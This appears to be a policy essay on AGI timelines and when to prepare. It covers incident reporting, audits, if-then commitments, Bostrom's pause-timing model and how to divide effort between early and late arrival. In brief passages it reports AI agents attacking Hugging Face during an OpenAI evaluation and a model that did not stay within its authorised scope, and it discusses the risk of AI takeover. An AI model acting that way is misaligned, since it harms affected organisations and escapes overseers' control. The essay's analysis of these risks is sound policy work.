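Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to collect more evidence about AI's risks, and they support reporting requirements and protection for whistleblowers. The two positions differ mainly on whether to restrict what companies can build before that evidence is available.

The attack on Hugging Face supports each side on a different point. Slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own evaluation, which didn't require any customer to adopt anything. But Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended, and both companies survived, which is consistent with society being fairly resilient. An attack on a hospital or a power grid might have been harder to recover from.

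The harm from acting too soon is also easy to underestimate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review, points out that everyone can see the failure when a government doesn't prepare and something goes wrong, but nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because a premature rule discouraged them. Such rules can also favour large companies that can afford to comply, and can hold back the use of AI to defend against attacks.

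### How long each measure takes

Yudkowsky borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due in thirty years, people wouldn't ignore it until year 29. Anyone who wanted to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when. A similar schedule for AI needs to include how long each measure takes and how much is lost by introducing it too soon. The entries below are rough judgements.

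| Measure | Time before it is useful | Cost of being too early | What to do first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Years, and hard to predict | Some results apply only to old systems | Train researchers and study current models |
| Incident reporting | One to two years, if it needs a law | Low | Start now |
| Audits | A year or more | Moderate, because auditors may check the wrong things | Train auditors and give them access |
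| International verification | Probably many years | Low for developing methods, high for a bad treaty | Develop and test the methods |
| Detailed technical rules | Several years | High | Give a regulator the power to write and revise them |
| Help for displaced workers | Years to set up | Low to prepare, high to pay for on a false forecast | Prepare now and pay when jobs disappear |

Incident reporting is the easiest case. A company that reports a security breach gives regulators useful information whether AGI is two years away or thirty, and the main drawbacks are paperwork and some embarrassment. Waiting does more harm than it seems to, because incidents that nobody reports will be missing from the record.

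Audits are harder to prepare for, because auditors need technical skill and access to systems that companies keep secret. The RAND review recommends evaluating dangerous abilities before a company releases a model, since a model that can help design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists. A government therefore has to start training evaluators before it hears of such a model. Early auditors will sometimes test for the wrong things, but they will probably learn faster by auditing than by waiting for perfect standards.

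International verification takes even longer to set up. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, after many years of negotiation. An agreement on AI would also require inspectors to check how countries use their data centres without learning commercial or military secrets. Working out how to do this costs little compared with a data centre, and it doesn't commit anyone to a treaty.

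The case for waiting is strongest for detailed technical rules. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. Negotiators then had to add rules for general-purpose models, which the first draft hadn't covered. The final law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but lets the Commission change that number without passing a new law. Collingridge recommended correctable decisions like this one, which should stay useful longer than a fixed number would.

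For jobs, the RAND review suggests responding to observable changes, such as unemployment and falling wages. But retraining programmes and portable benefits take years to legislate and set up, so even a policy of waiting for job losses requires some preparation. If AI replaced many kinds of office work at once, there might be too few comparable new jobs for retraining to help much.

Recent AI laws take effect slowly compared with the speed of AI progress. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report safety incidents, passed the legislature in June 2025 but takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Audits in Illinois start in 2028. In July 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 (National Law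 Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, slightly slower than the 3.6 months reported in November.

| Delay | Months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from passage to effect | 18.7 | About 25-fold |
| EU high-risk duties, from the old date to the new one | 16 | 16-fold |
| Illinois audits, from the start of 2027 | At least 12 | At least 8-fold |
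| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating, from "high" to "critical" | 7 | About 3-fold |

The last row covers OpenAI's risk ratings rather than a law. OpenAI first treated a new model's cybersecurity risk as "high" in February 2026 and first rated one "critical" on 1 September. A law that takes 18 months to come into force could be passed before the first of those dates and still not apply by the second.

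These figures describe mostly software tasks, so they don't show that a law becomes 25 times less useful while people wait for it. A duty to report incidents, for example, works much the same however capable the models are. The delay does more harm to rules about particular abilities, which may be out of date before anyone has to follow them. The delay is also a reason for governments to pass the simple laws early, because training staff would still take time even if a crisis sped up the vote.

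### Promises without a date

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action when a specific sign appears, whatever the date. Holden Karnofsky set out the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, its developer must make sure that consumers can't easily use it that way. Someone who expects such a model in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2050 can both accept this promise, because it requires little until the model exists.

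A promise to act when a chosen sign appears resembles a fire alarm that people agree on beforehand. One reply to Yudkowsky observes that people respond to fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, and suggests that training might make them respond to an arbitrary sign. But for the promise to work, the sign has to appear before the harm does, someone has to measure it, and the people who made the promise have to keep it even when they have a lot to lose by doing so.

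Whether companies keep their promises makes a large difference. In the previous section's example, the threshold for acting now was 36% if people got a usable warning before 80% of early arrivals. If companies keep their promises only half the time, people are protected in only 40% of early arrivals and the threshold falls to about 16%, so unreliable promises are a reason to do more in advance.

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its best-known promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The reasoning is understandable, since a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival overtake it. But competition was the most predictable obstacle to keeping the promise,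 and a commitment that lapses whenever rivals are close offers the least protection during a race.

Yet both companies paused some work a few months later. Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). After the incident on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause on training and using its most capable models with tools. It also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

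These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, even in a race. They are much weaker evidence that if-then commitments work, because most of the pauses followed accidents and the companies chose how long they would last. Anthropic paused after it had dropped its pledge, so the pledge wasn't necessary to make it stop. OpenAI's "critical" rating is a better example of a working commitment, since the company had defined the rating beforehand and restricted the model's full cybersecurity abilities when the model reached that level. But OpenAI itself measured the model, judged the result and decided how to respond.

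The RAND review recommends setting clear triggers for governments to reconsider their plans. One is an AI system that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, and another is the automation of more than half of AI research. But the review also warns against using these triggers as "trip wires" that automatically start a response. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and none of these milestones led to a dramatic change in policy.

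The two recommendations are compatible if a trigger only starts a review, which leaves room for judgement when a sign turns out to mean less than expected. But a government could then hold review after review and never act, so the trigger should at least come with a deadline for a decision and a named decision-maker.

### The price of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, delaying it can lead to deaths as well as financial losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when people alive today should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

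In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, it cures ageing and raises this to 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With *P* for the chance of that disaster, launching now increases life expectancy when

(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *P* below about 97%.

This compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. In his basic timing model, the yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one, and research reduces the risk at a continuous rate *r*. Solving the model shows that people should launch once the risk falls to

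(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

because after that, another year of waiting would cost more in ordinary deaths than it would save by reducing the risk.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait, if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |

The wait is longest when research progresses at a moderate rate. When research achieves little, waiting isn't worth the deaths, and when it works quickly, people don't need to wait long.

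The model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 (2.5%) a year, but Bostrom also says that 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The first year of delay would therefore bring less than a third of the deaths the model assumes. Deaths would rise in later years as the people alive today grew older.

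The choice of whose lives to count matters even more. Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are alive now and leaves future generations to later work. If people not yet born also count, a 50% chance of extinction is much worse than it is in his model, and longer waits are easier to justify. Critics also object that, by the same calculation, it would be acceptable to kill 97% of people if the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances.

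Bostrom's argument about *when* to pause depends less on these assumptions. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI-level systems exist, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with their work. A pause of a given length would therefore reduce risk more then than earlier. His more detailed models often favour moving quickly to AGI-level systems, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

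He also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Work could move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. And if people call for a pause that never happens, and no disaster follows, they may lose credibility.

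That last worry has had one informal test. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4. The companies didn't pause, and no catastrophe followed. Some people mocked the letter afterwards, but in 2026 Amodei and Altman were calling for slower progress. Credibility seems to recover when there is new evidence, though a second unheeded call might do more damage.

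A temporary pause can also become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts moratoriums that were soon lifted, such as the voluntary one on recombinant DNA research in 1974, with others that became indefinite legal bans. Bostrom thinks a company that gives up part of its lead to test a model avoids most of this danger, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But the leading company is only a few months ahead, so this kind of pause would be short. A pause by government or international agreement could last longer, but it would be harder to end and might require intrusive enforcement.

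If Bostrom is right about the best time to pause, the decision to pause can wait until AGI-level systems are close, but the means to carry it out must be prepared earlier. A longer pause would probably need several companies or countries to stop together, and each would want proof that the others had stopped. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors confirming that their biggest AI data centres were idle. The inspectors would need tested methods and access to the buildings, which the two governments could not arrange in the few months that a leading company is ahead of its rivals.

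## How should effort be divided between early and late arrival?

Anyone with limited money or time has to divide it between preparing for an AGI that arrives in two years and one that arrives in twenty. Preparing only for the median forecast year is the easiest method, but it can leave them unprepared if AGI comes earlier or later. Suppose a government expects AGI in 2031 and starts a course that will produce its first AI auditors in 2030. The auditors will still be in training if AGI comes in 2028, and they may have learned to inspect obsolete systems if it comes in 2045.

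The median year of a forecast is unlikely to be right. In his essay for Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 by US presidential term. The forecast gives a 28% chance that AGI arrives in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later still. Kokotajlo's median falls in the next term, so a plan that works only if AGI arrives in that term would fail about two times in three.

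### Probability times leverage

The value of a unit of effort aimed at a scenario is the scenario's probability times its leverage, which is how much good that effort does if AGI arrives at that time. If early arrival has a 20% chance and effort does five times as much good there, work aimed at early arrival is worth 0.2 × 5 = 1, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for work aimed at later arrival.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a formula for AI safety. He counted AI as "soon" if it arrived within 20 years and "later" if it arrived in the 50 years after that. Nobody knew how hard the safety problem was, even to within a factor of ten, so he assumed that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. An extra hour is then worth half as much once people have done twice as much work. This gives

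value of soon work / value of later work = (*p*ₛ/*p*ₗ) × (*n*ₛ/*n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ/*r*ₛ)

where *p* is the chance of each scenario, *n* is how relevant today's work will prove to be, and *r* is all the work that people will have done before they need the answer.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate three factors, and the median answers were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. These multiply to 3.3, so work on the less likely scenario was worth about three times as much, mainly because so few people would have time to do it.

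He then assumed the opposite about growth, that work done today attracts more work, so 1% more now means 1% more at every later date. Under this assumption, the result depends on how much work people have already done on each problem. Using his colleagues' median estimate, he found later work to be about one and a half times as valuable as soon work. He thought the truth lay in between, and that people might be investing too little in early scenarios.

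Cotton-Barratt's colleagues gave widely varying estimates. The first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest estimate of each quantity and 153 with the highest. He concluded that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, which fits the median estimates much better than the full range.

### What early work saves

One argument for giving early arrival extra weight is that governments and most researchers will have done little to prepare by 2028, so each person who has prepared will make a larger difference. *Timelines to what?* (2026), from the newsletter of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), relays a second argument from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If AGI comes soon, people can probably guess which companies, methods and politicians will matter, so they can target their work better. Early arrival is also probably more dangerous, so there is more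 risk to remove.

One reader of Ord's essay for Forethought adds that work aimed at early arrival usually stays useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less useful if AGI comes early. This is often true of research on current models but less true of political campaigns, since people may be less willing to listen in 2032 to a campaign that wrongly predicted AGI by 2028.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) gives the case against favoring early arrival. Later arrival leaves more time to recruit people, raise money and understand the problem. The community Forethought has in mind has grown by 10–25% a year, and at that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years. But this growth also makes each extra contribution less valuable, which partly offsets the advantage. If the value of extra work is inversely proportional to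 the total, as Cotton-Barratt assumed, a dollar that doubles while everyone else's spending also doubles buys no more safety than before.

Forethought also considers how good the future would be without an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Preventing a takeover is worth more if that future would be good. Two people at Forethought, identified only as Mia and Will, estimated the chance that a future without a takeover would avoid four other problems: extreme concentration of power, other catastrophes, leaders with bad values, and a failure to reflect on those values or reconcile them with other people's.

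| Full automation of AI research by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

(Mia's last figure seems to contain a slip, since her four probabilities multiply to 0.16.) Both thought that very fast progress in 2027 would make it easier for a few people to seize power, and that by 2045 China would be more likely to lead. On their figures, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

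Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two. For work that would improve a future without a takeover, such as preventing coups, Forethought tentatively favours focusing on AGI arriving around 2045, because a takeover is then less likely to make that work irrelevant.

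The calculation should include the value of what people save, but these estimates should have little influence on the result. Mia and Will say that they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. Their low figures for 2045 also depend on their judgment that a future under Chinese leadership would be worth much less. A factor of 1.3 to 1.5 is also small compared with the disagreement among Cotton-Barratt's colleagues, who thought the later problem would receive anywhere from 1.4 to 30 times as much work.

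### Which work should come first

Some kinds of work are better done early, whenever AGI arrives. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) compares the reasons for doing work early with the reasons for waiting until the danger is near.

The main reason to wait is what Ord called nearsightedness. A researcher who spends ten years making one kind of AI safe may find that companies build another kind, or that those companies would have solved the problem anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

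Other work loses value if people put it off. Changing a field's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way, and people who learn a skill early have more years to use it. An hour spent recruiting people early might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end can't replace starting on time. Ord was least sure how much this need for sequence mattered.

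Ord concluded that people should spend the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, training and growth, and leave most research on specific risks to later decades. He relied on a survey of experts whose median date for human-level AI was 2040. Cotton-Barratt replied that only people already working could do anything about early risks, while many people would be able to work on later ones. Ord's decade ended in 2024, so his argument now favours more direct research, even with his current median date of 2038.

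In 2026, Ord advised people with a broad distribution to prepare for early arrival without giving up slow projects. A book takes about five years to have much effect, counting the time to write it, publish it and find readers. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so a book keeps about 80% of its value. For someone who has since raised the chance to 40%, it still keeps 60%. Ord guesses that if a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI.

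If AGI arrives late, the world will also have changed, with different politicians in power and perhaps different companies leading AI. Ord therefore advises people to rely less on plans that depend on who is in charge today, to avoid claims that would discredit them if AGI came late, and to spend less time on daily AI news.

*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) lists choosing the plan that minimises regret as a common mistake. Suppose a quick project does 6 units of good if AGI comes early and 2 if it comes late, while a book does 0 if it comes early and 7 if it comes late. At worst, the book does 6 units less good than the quick project would have, and the quick project does 5 less than the book would have, so someone minimising their worst regret chooses the quick project. But if the chance of early arrival is one in five, the book does 5.6 units of good on average and the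 quick project only 2.8.

Ord thinks governments, academics and civil society prepare too little for early arrival, whereas people who already work on AI safety may be planning for it too heavily. One reader disagreed about the second group. He said many of them study problems other than alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) as if they had decades, without asking how anyone would solve those problems if AGI came soon. He also thought too few people were trying to delay AGI.

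### A worked split

Suppose early arrival has a 30% chance and effort has twice the leverage there. A planner spends a share *x* of a fixed budget on early arrival and the rest on late arrival. If each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, she should choose *x* to maximise

0.3 × 2 × ln *x* + 0.7 × 1 × ln(1 − *x*)

At the best split, moving a dollar either way gains nothing, so 0.6/*x* = 0.7/(1 − *x*), which gives *x* = 0.6/1.3, or about 46%.

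If returns are constant, every dollar spent on early arrival is worth 0.6 and every dollar spent on late arrival is worth 0.7, no matter how much the planner has already spent, so she should put everything into late arrival.

| Chance of early arrival | Early share, diminishing returns | Early share, constant returns |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 0% |
| 20% | 33% | 0% |
| 30% | 46% | 0% |
| 40% | 57% | 100% |
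| 50% | 67% | 100% |

With constant returns, changing the estimated chance of early arrival from 33% to 34% reverses the whole plan, but with diminishing returns such a change matters little. If the planner spends 46% of her money on early arrival and the true chance is only 20%, she loses about as much as if she had divided the money correctly but started with 3% less. An error in the leverage has a similar effect, so a planner can be fairly wrong about the date and still divide the money quite well.

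An individual can reasonably assume constant returns, because one person adds too little to the total effort to change the value of the next hour's work. She can specialise in preparing for either early or late arrival, depending on where her skills are most needed, and leave the other to someone else.

A foundation large enough to change the total should assume diminishing returns, but it also has to count what others spend. Suppose others already spend $70 million preparing for early arrival and $30 million preparing for late arrival, and the foundation has $50 million to add. The best amount to spend on early arrival, out of the combined $150 million, is about $69 million, and others already spend more than that. The foundation should therefore give all its money to late arrival, although the best overall split is nearly equal.

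The diminishing-returns argument for dividing effort applies most strongly to a government, which may spend more than everyone else combined. If it neglects either early or late arrival, private donors probably can't make up the difference.

A foundation also has to decide how quickly to spend. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* compares the best schedule in its model with a low constant rate of spending. For a safety problem of medium difficulty, the best schedule does 39.3% better if the median date for AGI is 2030, but only 12.0% better if it is 2050. Strategies that do well in many scenarios also spend faster than the constant rate. The model handles other people's research poorly. This is a serious weakness if AGI comes late, because others will have done much of the work by then.

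### People who acted on one view

In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the former journalist Matthews describes a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. He had expected to hear about global poverty and was dismayed that most people wanted to talk about AI. He wrote an article for Vox warning that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting the movement.

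Matthews now says it is "extremely, extremely obvious" that he was wrong. The people he met included Chris Olah, who more or less founded the study of what happens inside neural networks and later co-founded Anthropic. Amanda Askell later shaped the personality of Anthropic's Claude models, and Buck Shlegeris founded Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Matthews had assumed that if AI were so important, computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. He now thinks they were worse at prediction than he had believed, or less interested in it.

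These impressive careers are a poor sample of what happens to people who enter a field early. Matthews admits he doesn't remember everyone he met, and people are more likely to remember those who became famous. He also works for the funder that used to be Open Philanthropy, which has long supported AI safety. And influence doesn't necessarily make AI safer, since some people who worry about AI think Anthropic has sped up the race.

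The early entrants didn't need to expect AGI soon to justify starting when they did. Someone whose median estimate for AGI was 2040 had good reason to start in 2015, because founding a research field takes years. Olah's work was the kind of specific research that Ord had mostly recommended leaving until later, but Ord made an exception for early research that would attract other researchers, as Olah's did.

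The choice also looks reasonable given what people knew in 2015. Cotton-Barratt's median estimate implies about an 18% chance of AI by 2035, leaving out arrival after 2085. Few people were working on safety, so a career in it could have been a good bet even if progress had then stalled. Matthews was wrong to dismiss the possibility, but someone who took it seriously and still chose to work on malaria could have defended that choice well.

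Funders have also faced the opposite accusation, that they expected AGI too late. In 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy of basing its grants on bad forecasts. His main examples were Cotra's report on biological anchors, which gave a median of about 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%. Yudkowsky said Open Philanthropy's staff had told him to expect decisions based on roughly these views. He asked for evidence that anyone who expected AGI sooner and thought catastrophe more likely had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT.

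People who had worked with the funder replied that many of its staff expected AGI sooner or thought the risk was higher. One believed that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at earlier and more dangerous scenarios, because staff thought they could achieve more there. If so, staff were multiplying each scenario's probability by their leverage in it, and the median in a published report would be a bad guide to their grants. But this was one person's impression, and a list of grants sorted by assumed arrival date would be much better evidence.

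Yudkowsky doesn't accept a small stated chance of early AGI as a defence. He compares it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who announces a 10% chance that it will sink within a week, just as others start heading for the lifeboats. This complaint is fair if the statement persuades people to do nothing, but less so if the funder acts on the 10%. With a 10% chance of early arrival and five times as much leverage in that case, the formula above gives early work about a 36% share of effort.

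Cotra's median in 2020 was about twenty years earlier than Metaculus's, so it was hardly complacent by the standards of the time. Yudkowsky deserves credit for objecting to it early, but he published no forecast of his own that people could compare with hers. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and one critic replied that he might still prove wrong in the other direction, by expecting AI too early.

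### Choosing a career

Coefficient Giving considers a policy graduate who could take a two-year master's degree from January 2027 or go straight to work. The degree would make her 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, after which it would make no difference. If she plans for a median arrival date at the end of 2033, seven years of ordinary work and five years at 1.4 times the effect are equal.

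The newsletter then replaces the single date with an estimate of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Based on Greenblatt's views, it assigns 15% of the total importance to decisions made before 2029, 25% to those made in 2029–2032, 20% to 2033–2036 and 40% to later years. It also assumes that work has three times as much leverage before 2029 as in 2029–2036. The table leaves out the years after 2036, when the two choices are equally good.

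| Method | Straight to work | Degree first |
|---|---|---|
| Years until the median | 7 | 7 |
| Importance of decisions | 60 | 63 |
| Importance times leverage | 90 | 63 |

The threefold leverage estimate is very rough. The newsletter took it from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question. However, the job is the better choice if early work has just 1.2 times the leverage of later work, so the answer doesn't depend on the factor being as high as three.

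The choice depends more on how useful a beginner is. The example assumes that the graduate does as much good in her first two years as in any later two, which is unlikely in an entry-level job. If those first years were less than 40% as useful as later ones, and the degree let her skip the slow start, the degree would again be the better option.

People with the same forecast can therefore make different choices. Todd told Qureshi (2026) that a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage, and that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest dates. An official who can change policy in 2027 may have retired by 2045, when the graduate could be running a department.

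*Enough about AI timelines* avoids the question by recommending actions that work at any date, such as asking politicians to support a pause in AI development. This is sensible for actions that take little time, like writing a letter, but a graduate still has to choose between a job and a degree. Keeping the choice open may help. The Coefficient Giving example comes from someone on a four-year leave of absence from a master's degree who probably won't go back.
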